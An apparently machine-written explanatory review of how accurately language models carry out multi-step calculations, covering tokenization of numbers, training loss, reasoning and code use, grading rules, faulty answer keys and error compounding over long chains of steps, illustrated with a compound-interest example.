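# Fluent Solutions, Wrong Numbers: How Accurately Language Models Carry Out Multi-Step Calculations

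## What a worked solution is and how a language model writes numbers

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs on very large collections of writing and offer them to the public as chatbots. People use the chatbots for calculations such as loan balances, doses and the load on a beam. The chatbot usually replies with a worked solution, which is an answer that shows the steps from the chosen formula to the final number. The final number can be wrong even when the solution reads well.

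Take a bank deposit. Someone puts $50,000 into an account that pays 5% a year, compounded weekly, and wants to know the balance after 18 months. Weekly compounding means that the bank adds one fifty-second of the yearly rate every week, and that each week's interest earns interest from then on. A year and a half has 78 weeks, so the balance is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^78.

The weekly rate, 0.05/52, is about 0.096%. The bracket raised to the 78th power is 1.0778453, so the balance is $53,892.27. Each of the four errors below would make this solution wrong.

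| Kind of error | What goes wrong here | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error: the right operation on the right numbers, with a wrong result | The power comes out as 1.0788453, one digit off | $53,942.27 |
| Unit error: a missing or wrong conversion between units | Eighteen months become 72 weeks, at four weeks to the month | about $53,582 |
| Formula error: an equation or method that does not fit the problem | Simple interest: 50,000 × (1 + 0.05 × 1.5) | $53,750 |
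| Rounding error: a value rounded too early or to the wrong precision | The weekly rate becomes 0.1% before the power | about $54,054 |

All four totals are within 0.6% of the correct total. The explanation around each could be almost identical, and nobody could tell from the total alone which error produced it.

The question comes from *The ORCA Benchmark*, a test of everyday calculations. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) put it to five public chatbots in October 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered $53,906.50. Two of the others had the right total, and the fifth missed it by $1.82. No compounding interval could produce ChatGPT-5's or Claude's total, because even continuous compounding would bring the balance after a year and a half to only 50,000 × e^0.075, or $53,894.21. Herambourg and colleagues class both as calculation errors,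 which is consistent with this. They also report a miscalculated power that is visible in the written working. In a retirement problem, xAI's Grok 4 put 40,000 × 1.07^32 at about $348,659, but the correct value is $348,610.83.

The same generation of systems that makes these errors also proves new theorems. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) starts from this contrast. Language models had won medals at international competitions, and mathematicians, including Fields medallists, were using them to solve open problems, yet leading models still failed to add two long numbers reliably. The question here is therefore narrow: how often is a well-written solution numerically wrong, for which of these reasons, and is this changing?

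### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, a single digit or a group of up to three digits. For each new position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains this procedure using conditional probability: the probability of an answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

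A language model writes numbers by the same procedure as other text, with no built-in calculator. *DEL* (2026), a paper on how to train models on numbers, notes that the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families are all trained on digits with the same loss as every other token. The loss is a penalty that training is designed to reduce. At each position it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text.

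### How a number becomes tokens

Before a language model reads text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. Early tokenizers treated numbers like any other string and gave the most common strings their own tokens, so which numbers got one was haphazard. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate this with the GPT-3 tokenizer of 2020, in which 710 might have its own token and 711 might not. Developers then either made every digit a token or gave a token to every string of one, two or three digits.

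Both designs are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models among those that split numbers into single digits, and the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models among those that use groups of three. Bie and colleagues report that GPT-5 also uses groups of three, and they found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 goes digit by digit. Splitting a number into single digits produces more tokens. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows 922,436.38 as five tokens for GPT-4o (922, a comma, 436, a point, 38) and as ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

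A tokenizer can group digits in threes from either end. GPT-5's tokenizer starts at the left, so 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. A person writing thousands separators starts at the right and gets 1|234|567. Only grouping from the right gives each group a fixed place value. When grouping starts at the left, the token 123 can stand for 123 thousand or 1.23 million, depending on how many digits follow.

Singh and Strouse measured how the grouping of digits into tokens affects accuracy. They gave GPT-3.5 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, such as 8302080 + 3529456, first as plain digits and then with commas, which force the tokenizer to group from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. A # or a $ in the same place worked about as well as a comma, and padding the problem with extra tokens did not help. When the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, so that its groups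 no longer lined up with theirs, the model got only 8.25% of the plain-digit problems right. In nearly all of its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong.

Those models date from March 2023, and GPT-4 already lost less accuracy (84.4% against 98.9%). But the arithmetic was identical in both conditions, so the notation alone accounted for the difference. Some developers have since acted on this finding. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason.

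### Each written digit becomes input

People add from the right because each column can pass an amount, called a carry, to the column on its left, but a model writes its answer from the left. To answer 347 + 258 = 605, a model that writes single digits must produce the 6 first. That digit is 6 only because 7 + 8 in the last column sends a carry to the middle column, which then sends one to the first. If 258 were 252, there would be no carries and the answer would be 599. The model therefore has to write a first digit that depends on the last digits of the problem before it has written any of the columns in between.

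*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) connects this to training. The loss covers one token at a time, so at the first position it rewards only the 6. It doesn't directly reward working out the carry, which the model learns, if at all, because doing so helps it get the 6 right. With three-digit tokens, the model has to produce all of 605 in one step. A blind guess then has a one in a thousand chance of being right, instead of one in ten, and if the model writes 604, the loss gives no credit for the two correct digits.

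To test how much step size matters, Baeumel and colleagues trained very small models on three-digit sums, with the digits reversed so that carries ran in the direction of writing. The best digit-by-digit models got every test sum right, while the best models that read and wrote whole numbers averaged 85%. This does not mean single digits are the better design for a commercial model, which writes digits in the usual order and so still faces the carry problem that the reversal removed.

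Each step builds on the digits already written. If the third line of the deposit calculation has 1.0788453, the fourth line multiplies 50,000 by that number, and may well do so correctly. The model can write a correction further down, but it cannot go back and change the token. A failed solution therefore typically contains one slip followed by several correct steps that use the wrong number.

### Why fluency and exactness come apart

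The sentence that gives the balance could begin "After 18 months you will have", "The balance comes to" or "Your deposit grows to", and a model can nearly always finish any of these grammatically. It has no such freedom when it writes the number, because only one digit is acceptable after "$53,8".

This change does not affect the loss. If the model gives the correct digit, 9, a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 is on 8 or on 2. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which mistaking 3 for 4 incurs the same loss as mistaking 3 for 7. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the digit stands for ten thousand dollars or for a cent. In a solution of 200 tokens, the final balance may take up five, and they count as much toward the loss as any other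 five.

Zuo and colleagues tested whether a loss that ignores the distance between numbers makes models less accurate. They trained open models of 0.5 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with and without an added loss term that accounts for this distance. The term improved accuracy on word problems, plain arithmetic, clock reading and questions about charts. So the standard loss causes some of the errors, at least in models of that size.

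The standard loss does not distinguish near misses from other wrong numbers, but this cannot fully explain why models miscalculate. For a correct sum in the training text, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model gives all the probability to the correct digits. With enough examples and enough capacity, a model trained this way should therefore calculate exactly. Part of the problem is the examples. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) points out that numbers are sparse in ordinary text and that most of them are round numbers, common dates and small integers. Dutulescu and colleagues ask how many times the token 153 would have to occur before a model could learn how it differs from 154.

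OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, while errors persist on arbitrary rare facts, such as a pet's birthday, because they follow none. Arithmetic resembles both. Its rules are as regular as those of spelling, but a particular sum of two long numbers has probably never appeared anywhere before, so a model that has learned many sums but no reliable procedure has no reliable way to find the answer.

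One pair of problems shows the result neatly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. It answered 622.4, which is right. Then they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, and it answered 457.6, when the correct result is 490.2. The two problems are about equally hard for a person with a pencil. But the first is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is all over the internet, and the second is nothing in particular. A follow-up on a newer system, OpenAI's o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found large improvements and the same tendency: o1 still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. (The tasks there were ciphers and word games, so for arithmetic this is only suggestive.)

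### Written reasoning, reasoning models and code

Written reasoning is the text of intermediate steps that a model produces on the way to an answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so later steps can use a carry or partial product that is already written down. The model therefore doesn't have to do the whole calculation internally before writing the first digit of the answer.

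A reasoning model is trained to write a long intermediate text of this kind before it answers. The current generation of these models began with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 (*Towards Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). Developers train them with reinforcement learning in addition to next-token prediction. The model produces many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. When the reward depends on the final answer, this differs from the training described above, because an attempt with a wrong balance gets no reward, however good its prose.

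In some models, users can switch the long reasoning on or off or set its amount, and the number of tokens varies enormously as a result. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 used an average of 21 tokens for a single addition at its minimal setting and 3,779 at its maximal one, while the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.1 used 13 without reasoning and 5,515 with it. Ni's figures for Google's newer Gemini 3, over a mixed set of number tasks, are 293 and 6,247 tokens per request. A test score for "GPT-5" therefore means little unless the setting is known.

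With code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the result goes into the answer. Here the program could be the single line `50000*(1+0.05/52)**78`. The computer will almost certainly calculate the power correctly, but the model still has to supply the 52 and the 78 and copy the result into its final sentence. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code for plain additions, the few remaining errors occurred when it had not used the tool or had miscopied the tool's answer.

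## How numerical accuracy is measured

Most tests report final-answer accuracy, the share of problems where the model's final number counts as correct, regardless of the steps. A person, a short program or another language model checks each number against an answer key. The score depends on how well the model calculates, how close an answer has to be to count as correct, what the model is given besides the question, and whether the key is right.

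### Exact match and relative tolerance

Exact match requires the model's number to equal the reference to the last required digit, so the score measures how often a model is wrong but not by how much. The ORCA test, the source of the deposit question, uses this rule. ChatGPT-5's balance was only 0.03% too high, but it received no more credit than a much larger error would have.

Tests in science and engineering often use a relative tolerance instead. An answer a passes against a reference r if

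|a − r| / |r| ≤ τ,

where τ might be 0.05, or 5%. There are good reasons for some tolerance, since two careful people may round differently or look up slightly different constants. But 5% is a lot of room. Suppose a model misreads 18 months as 6 and calculates 50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^26 = $51,265.14. This invented answer leaves out about two thirds of the interest. It is $2,627.13 too low, which is 4.9% of the correct balance, so it fails under exact match and passes at 5%. All four wrong totals in the earlier table of errors would pass too.

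Whether an error falls within a tolerance depends on the quantity asked for as much as on the percentage. If the question had asked for the interest alone, the same misreading would have given $1,265.14 instead of $3,892.27, a 67% error that fails under both rules.

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower rule. Its test consists of 150 program templates for engineering problems. Each template draws new input values and computes the answer and every intermediate value. An answer passes if it is within 0.2% of the reference or within one unit of the last digit shown, with a limit of 1% for answers that show few digits. Halving or doubling the tolerance did not reverse the order of any two models whose scores clearly differed. Small differences still matter for the best models. Of the 126 answers that the top five models got fully wrong, 38 were within 0.2% of the reference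 and failed only because the question specified the number of digits.

The grader also has to find the number in the response and recognise it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18, but the grading program gave it no credit. Other responses contain no readable answer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), which tested long arithmetic procedures, reports that such responses made up 28.8% of the wrong answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95 steps. In the engineering test, GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses because it ran out of room for its reasoning. It ranked seventh of eleven models when those responses were counted as wrong and first when they were excluded.

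### Choosing an answer and computing one

Multiple choice avoids these difficulties because the grader only has to read a letter, but the options help the model. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, using 670 questions from AtmosSci-Bench, an existing atmospheric science set with 67 templates and ten sets of numbers for each. In one condition, the model saw four options and answered with a letter. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a Python function, and the grader compared the function's output with the answer key at 5% tolerance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% when it had to write the function.

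Part of such a gap could be luck. Suppose a model can really solve a share k of the questions and picks one of the four options at random for the rest. Its score is then p = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

For Gemini's 94.5% this comes to 92.7%, so random guessing explains very little. The 5% tolerance might also have been too strict, so Ran and colleagues graded the same computed answers again at 10% and 20%. Gemini's score rose only to 61.0% and 61.9%, which means that most of its failures were far off. (This check works in one direction only. Slips smaller than 5% had already passed.)

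Errors in the answer keys affected scores much more. Two models audited each template, and two others solved it without seeing the key. Ran and colleagues rejected a template only if both auditors objected and the two solvers either agreed on an answer that differed from the key or contradicted each other. After a final check for differences in units, they judged 19 of the 67 templates faulty. On the remaining 480 questions, Gemini's computed score was 78.3%, up from 60.0%, while its score with options rose only from 94.5% to 96.5%. When the key is wrong, a correct calculation is marked wrong, but a model given options can still pick the one nearest to its result.

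| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 94.5% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| With options, corrected for guessing | 92.7% | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Computed, 5% tolerance | 60.0% | 49.6% | 43.3% |
| Computed, 20% tolerance | 61.9% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
| Gap between corrected and 20% scores | 30.8 points | 20.5 points | 38.3 points |
| Same gap without the faulty templates | 15.5 points | 12.1 points | 26.7 points |

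A gap of 12 to 27 points therefore remains. This range covers only these three models, because for the other three in the comparison Ran and colleagues had only published option scores on the full set. One cause, visible in the responses, is that a model often reached the same wrong value in both conditions and, when it had options, chose the nearest one. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its own value was not on the list. The correction for guessing assumes a random pick, so it does not account for this. On questions with several parts, a model could also earn full credit for a single letter when one of the quantities it computed was wrong.

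Even the reduced gap may be somewhat too large, because some faulty questions may have survived the audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, again writing programs, scored 96.0% on 436 other problems that Ran and colleagues had checked themselves. Those questions are different, so the comparison is not conclusive, but a model that accurate should probably not fail a fifth of a set without faulty questions.

When a model answers with a program, the grader knows exactly which number to check and can convert its units, but the computer does the arithmetic. A high score shows that the model set up the calculation correctly, but doesn't measure whether it would have reached the same number in prose. Grading the program's output also penalises models that program badly. The choice between code and prose made little difference for the stronger models, whose scores on the 436 problems differed by about three points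 at most.

### Marking the steps

Step-level grading checks each step of a solution separately, because the final number alone cannot show where a solution went wrong or whether a right answer came from sound steps. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, applied it to four models on three types of problem: multiplying two five-digit numbers, finding two numbers from their sum and product, and finding whole numbers x and y that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 5y². Each type had ten problems, and each model attempted each problem three times.

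| Correct final answers out of 30 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit multiplication | 2 | 28 | 30 | 4 |
| Sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Whole-number equations | 8 | 21 | 25 | 20 |

In the problem sets where some answers were wrong, each solution step was then given one of four labels. A procedural error is a slip in copying, arithmetic or algebra. A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of the problem or the mathematics, and an impasse is a point where the solver cannot go on. Every other step is "conditionally correct", meaning correct given the steps before it. In the deposit example, a wrong power would be one procedural error, and the correct multiplication after it would be conditionally correct. Most steps were conditionally correct, and procedural errors were the most common fault. In the multiplications, they often came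 at the end, when the model added up the partial products. GPT-4o got 14 products right when two agents discussed the problem, compared with 2 when it worked alone.

A model, o1, produced the labels. A human expert checked 70 steps and agreed with o1 at a Cohen's kappa of 0.737, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With GPT-4o as the labeller, kappa was only 0.366. The expert saw the labels first, which probably raised both figures. Zhang and Graf also found wrong final answers with no identifiable wrong step, including some of o1's own on the whole-number equations, and suggest that predicting tokens instead of calculating leads to subtle inaccuracies. A simpler explanation is that the labeller missed an error, since the answer cannot be wrong if every step is right and the model copies the result correctly.

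*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests how well models find errors, using 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to mathematics problems. The model being tested has to identify the first wrong step in each solution or mark all steps as correct. In one example, the task is to find n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28° instead of 152°. Only the first error counts, because it is unclear what "correct" should mean for steps that build on a wrong value.

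The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and the small reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. People found the task hard too. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution, yet Zheng and colleagues had to discard about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of five annotators agreed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement over physics solutions. In their pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% on the exact step of the error.

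These labels let researchers count right answers with wrong steps. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those to olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024. Annotators also counted a missing justification as an error, so the 51.8% is not a rate of miscalculation. Yeadon and colleagues examined newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on very hard physics questions, and 24 of the 154 correct answers contained a false step. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports 4 of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, but its questions were chosen because a weaker model had reached the right answer only by invalid reasoning.

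The share of correct steps can also make a model look better than it is. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a successor to ProcessBench, people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to open-ended problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Gull and colleagues check arithmetic with a program that recalculates every displayed calculation it can read and flags any result that is not a correct rounding. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had almost the same final-answer accuracy (98.7% and 98.8%), but the program flagged 14.3% of Claude's correct answers and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. The highest rate was 23.2%, for a Qwen model without a reasoning setting. That model also displayed far more calculations than the others, and the program has less to flag when a model shows less arithmetic.

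The flags are reliable. An expert confirmed 171 of the 189 they reached a decision on. But even with a language model judging the steps that the program had passed, the two checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct results, the program caught none and four model judges caught at most about a third.

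Tolerance also affects how intermediate steps are scored. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* reports that seven models reached the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12–20% of examples. Some of those steps were small approximations. With a tolerance of 1% on each step, the portion of one model's solutions before the first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%.

### New numbers, new wording and repeated attempts

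A model may solve a published problem because its training text included the problem and answer. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. According to Zhang and Graf, models often performed differently on the new versions than on the original problems, especially when the numbers or complexity changed and not just the names.

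Newer results look better. Ran and colleagues made 1,730 versions of their own problems with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording, and none of their 16 model configurations did significantly worse on either set. Their test could not have detected an advantage of less than about two points on the original versions. A computer also did the arithmetic instead of the model, so awkward numbers could not cause calculation errors. Gull and colleagues likewise found no significant change from rewording.

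The engineering templates give a better idea of how changing the numbers affects calculations in prose. On 58 of the templates, all 15 versions need the same derivation. Even the five best models got some versions right and others wrong on 7% to 34% of these templates. But each model answered each version only once, so the change in numbers may not explain the mixed results. A model might also have failed a version it solved if it had tried again.

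Repeating the question settles this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four closely related questions, and collected six answers to each question from 18 models. Ordinary accuracy is c/6, where c is the number of correct answers. For consistency, they calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

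(c/6) × ((c − 1)/5) × ((c − 2)/4) × ((c − 3)/3).

If a model answers a question six times and gets one answer wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is 33%. Multiplying this chance across the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The 86% average is higher than that because errors tend to fall on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

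Most of this has little to do with calculation. Misread images, such as miscounted objects or misjudged directions, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the mathematical and symbolic questions alone, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% on the stricter measure. But only three of the 136 families are plain arithmetic, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so neither figure shows how often models get everyday sums wrong. In 42 of the 132 slips in simple text procedures, the worked solution reached the correct result step by step, but the response ended with a different one. The smallest models made nearly all of the 132 slips.

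### Wrong answer keys

These scores all depend on the answer key, and the keys of several well-known tests contain many errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation that Ansari and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

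Other questions have no single right answer. One question about metal fatigue omits the maximum number of load cycles, which affects the result. The answer key uses 10⁷, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a model can calculate correctly and still be marked wrong.

The largest of these audits covered six physics tests. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 308 apparent errors, in most cases answers by GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders had rejected. In 194 cases the question or the answer key was wrong, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were errors by the model. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 13.0% to 94.6% on PRISM-Physics, which a rule-based program had graded.

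The "before" and "after" figures do not cover quite the same questions, because the physicists removed many they found unacceptable. For four of the six tests, they also reviewed only rejected answers, so they could not find wrong answers that had passed. The corrected scores may therefore be a little too high. But the original scores were so far off that a low score on an unaudited test is weak evidence that a model cannot calculate.

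Test makers increasingly use agreement between models to check or even produce their answer keys, but this can also fail. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of Ran and colleagues' 48 runs gave the same wrong value, which a majority vote would have made the answer key.

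## Controlled tests with long numbers and long chains of steps

A controlled test changes one feature of a calculation at a time, such as the number of digits or steps. A computer generates both the problems and the answers, so researchers can make as many as they need at any length. They can then measure how errors build up as a calculation grows.

### When every step carries the same risk

The simplest theory assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other steps, and that it never repairs a slip. The chance that n steps in a row are all correct is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which half of all attempts fail:

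n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 90% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 14 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

A model that gets 99% of single steps right therefore gets about half of 69-step calculations wrong. If no more than one answer in ten can be wrong, the calculations can have at most ten steps.

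In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned this into an argument against language models as such, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it.) He treated each token as a step. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can make e smaller but not zero, so on this view only a different kind of model would solve the problem.

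Taken literally, the argument predicts too many wrong answers. GPT-5 uses an average of 3,779 tokens per addition at its maximal reasoning setting. If one token in a thousand ruined the answer, only about 2% of these additions would be right. Long reasoning would then make models worse at arithmetic, but in the experiments below it makes them much better. Either tokens that ruin the answer are far rarer than one in a thousand, or a model can recover from many of its wrong tokens.

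Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether the two assumptions hold for real systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. A model that reasons in writing can detect and correct a wrong answer it has already written, so the risk of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer.

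Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keep both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. They write the length at which a model still succeeds with probability s as

H = ln s / ln p.

When p is close to 1, −ln p is almost equal to 1 − p, so the length for 50% success is about 0.69/(1 − p). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising the accuracy per step from 99.0% to 99.1% adds 8 steps, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347. On a test of short questions, a gain of 0.1 percentage points looks like no progress, even if the model can now complete calculations twice as long.

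### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models by giving each one a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its value, add it to the running total and report the new total. It never had to choose a method or recall a fact, so any error came from carrying out the steps.

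Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families answered without written reasoning. Qwen3-32B lasted longest, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. The p^n model assumes constant accuracy, which would have to be about 95.5% per turn to produce this result. Qwen3-32B's accuracy instead started near 100% and declined as the run went on, so that assumption fails here.

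Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new value to the total it had last reported, so carrying a wrong total forward does not by itself explain the decline. The arithmetic itself was not hard for the models, which stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up values or only added two numbers. They did worse when they had to remember and update a total, and worst when they also had to look up the values.

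The remaining possible causes are the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in which they controlled how many totals were wrong. When all the earlier totals were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. The more wrong totals the history contained, the worse every model did at turn 100, including the largest.

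Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect outside arithmetic. Seven open models answered hard multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers earlier in the conversation. When they chose a wrong option, more than 75% of the time it was one they had already seen.

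The Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect when reasoning was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The reasoning text did not refer to the earlier answers, which may be why errors in those answers did not lower accuracy.

Wrong text can still make reasoning models less accurate, though. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a failed draft before they attempted the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Even in runs where it correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b did much worse than it did without a draft. In such runs, models from Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than without a draft.

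Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and searched for the largest number of words at which the models still got the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. The table gives the results for four commercial models with reasoning and the accuracy per step that the p^n model implies.

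| Model | Words added in one reply at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These four models would look the same on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5's chains were 18 times as long as Gemini's. The lengths are rough because each is based on only 20 to 50 runs. A model can also, in principle, add a list of numbers in parallel, so 2,176 words may not require 2,176 consecutive steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are much harder to multiply in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the chains again became much longer when the models used it.

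### Hiding the history and taking votes

If wrong text causes further errors, hiding it from the model may help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A system with a 1% error rate per move would typically fail after about 100 moves.

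Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move and showed it only what it needed for that move. They repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the correct answer has probability p in each vote and competes with a single wrong one. It then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 99% and k = 4, the error rate per move drops from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred million. That gives about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, which their system did.

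Voting helped much less in the running-total test, where Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal gain. One likely reason is that the model's earlier mistakes were still in its context and influenced every vote. But the model kept its total correct for longer when they removed all but the most recent turns from its history.

Voting also works only if the correct answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (2026) points out that a single step the model consistently gets wrong makes the whole chain fail, even with majority voting and excellent performance on every other step. The p^n model doesn't account for such a step because it assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. The repeated questions in Humanity's First Exam showed that these consistent errors do occur.

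*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a successful 196-step run through MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint and in which a single wrong bit spoils the result. The model used tools for the steps and repeated votes for exact arithmetic on large numbers. A run of this length is consistent with the p^n formula, although some researchers cite long successful runs as evidence against it. Under the formula, 196 steps would succeed 14% of the time at 99% accuracy per step and 82% of the time at 99.9%. To test the formula, researchers need success rates at several lengths or the positions of the errors.

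### Adding two long numbers

Adding two 50-digit numbers is also a chain of steps, one for each column. Bie and colleagues at Google generated 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and gave all 10,000 to six models, with the instruction to write only the answer. A lenient grading program removed any commas and accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, even if the model then replaced it with a wrong one.

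All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The errors followed patterns, and Bie and colleagues describe two main types. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011 can illustrate both.

| Error | What goes wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The numbers are one column out of line, as in 5,555,550 + 123,456 | 5,679,006 |
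| Close carry, missed | The hundreds come to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, but the carry never reaches the thousands | 678,011 |
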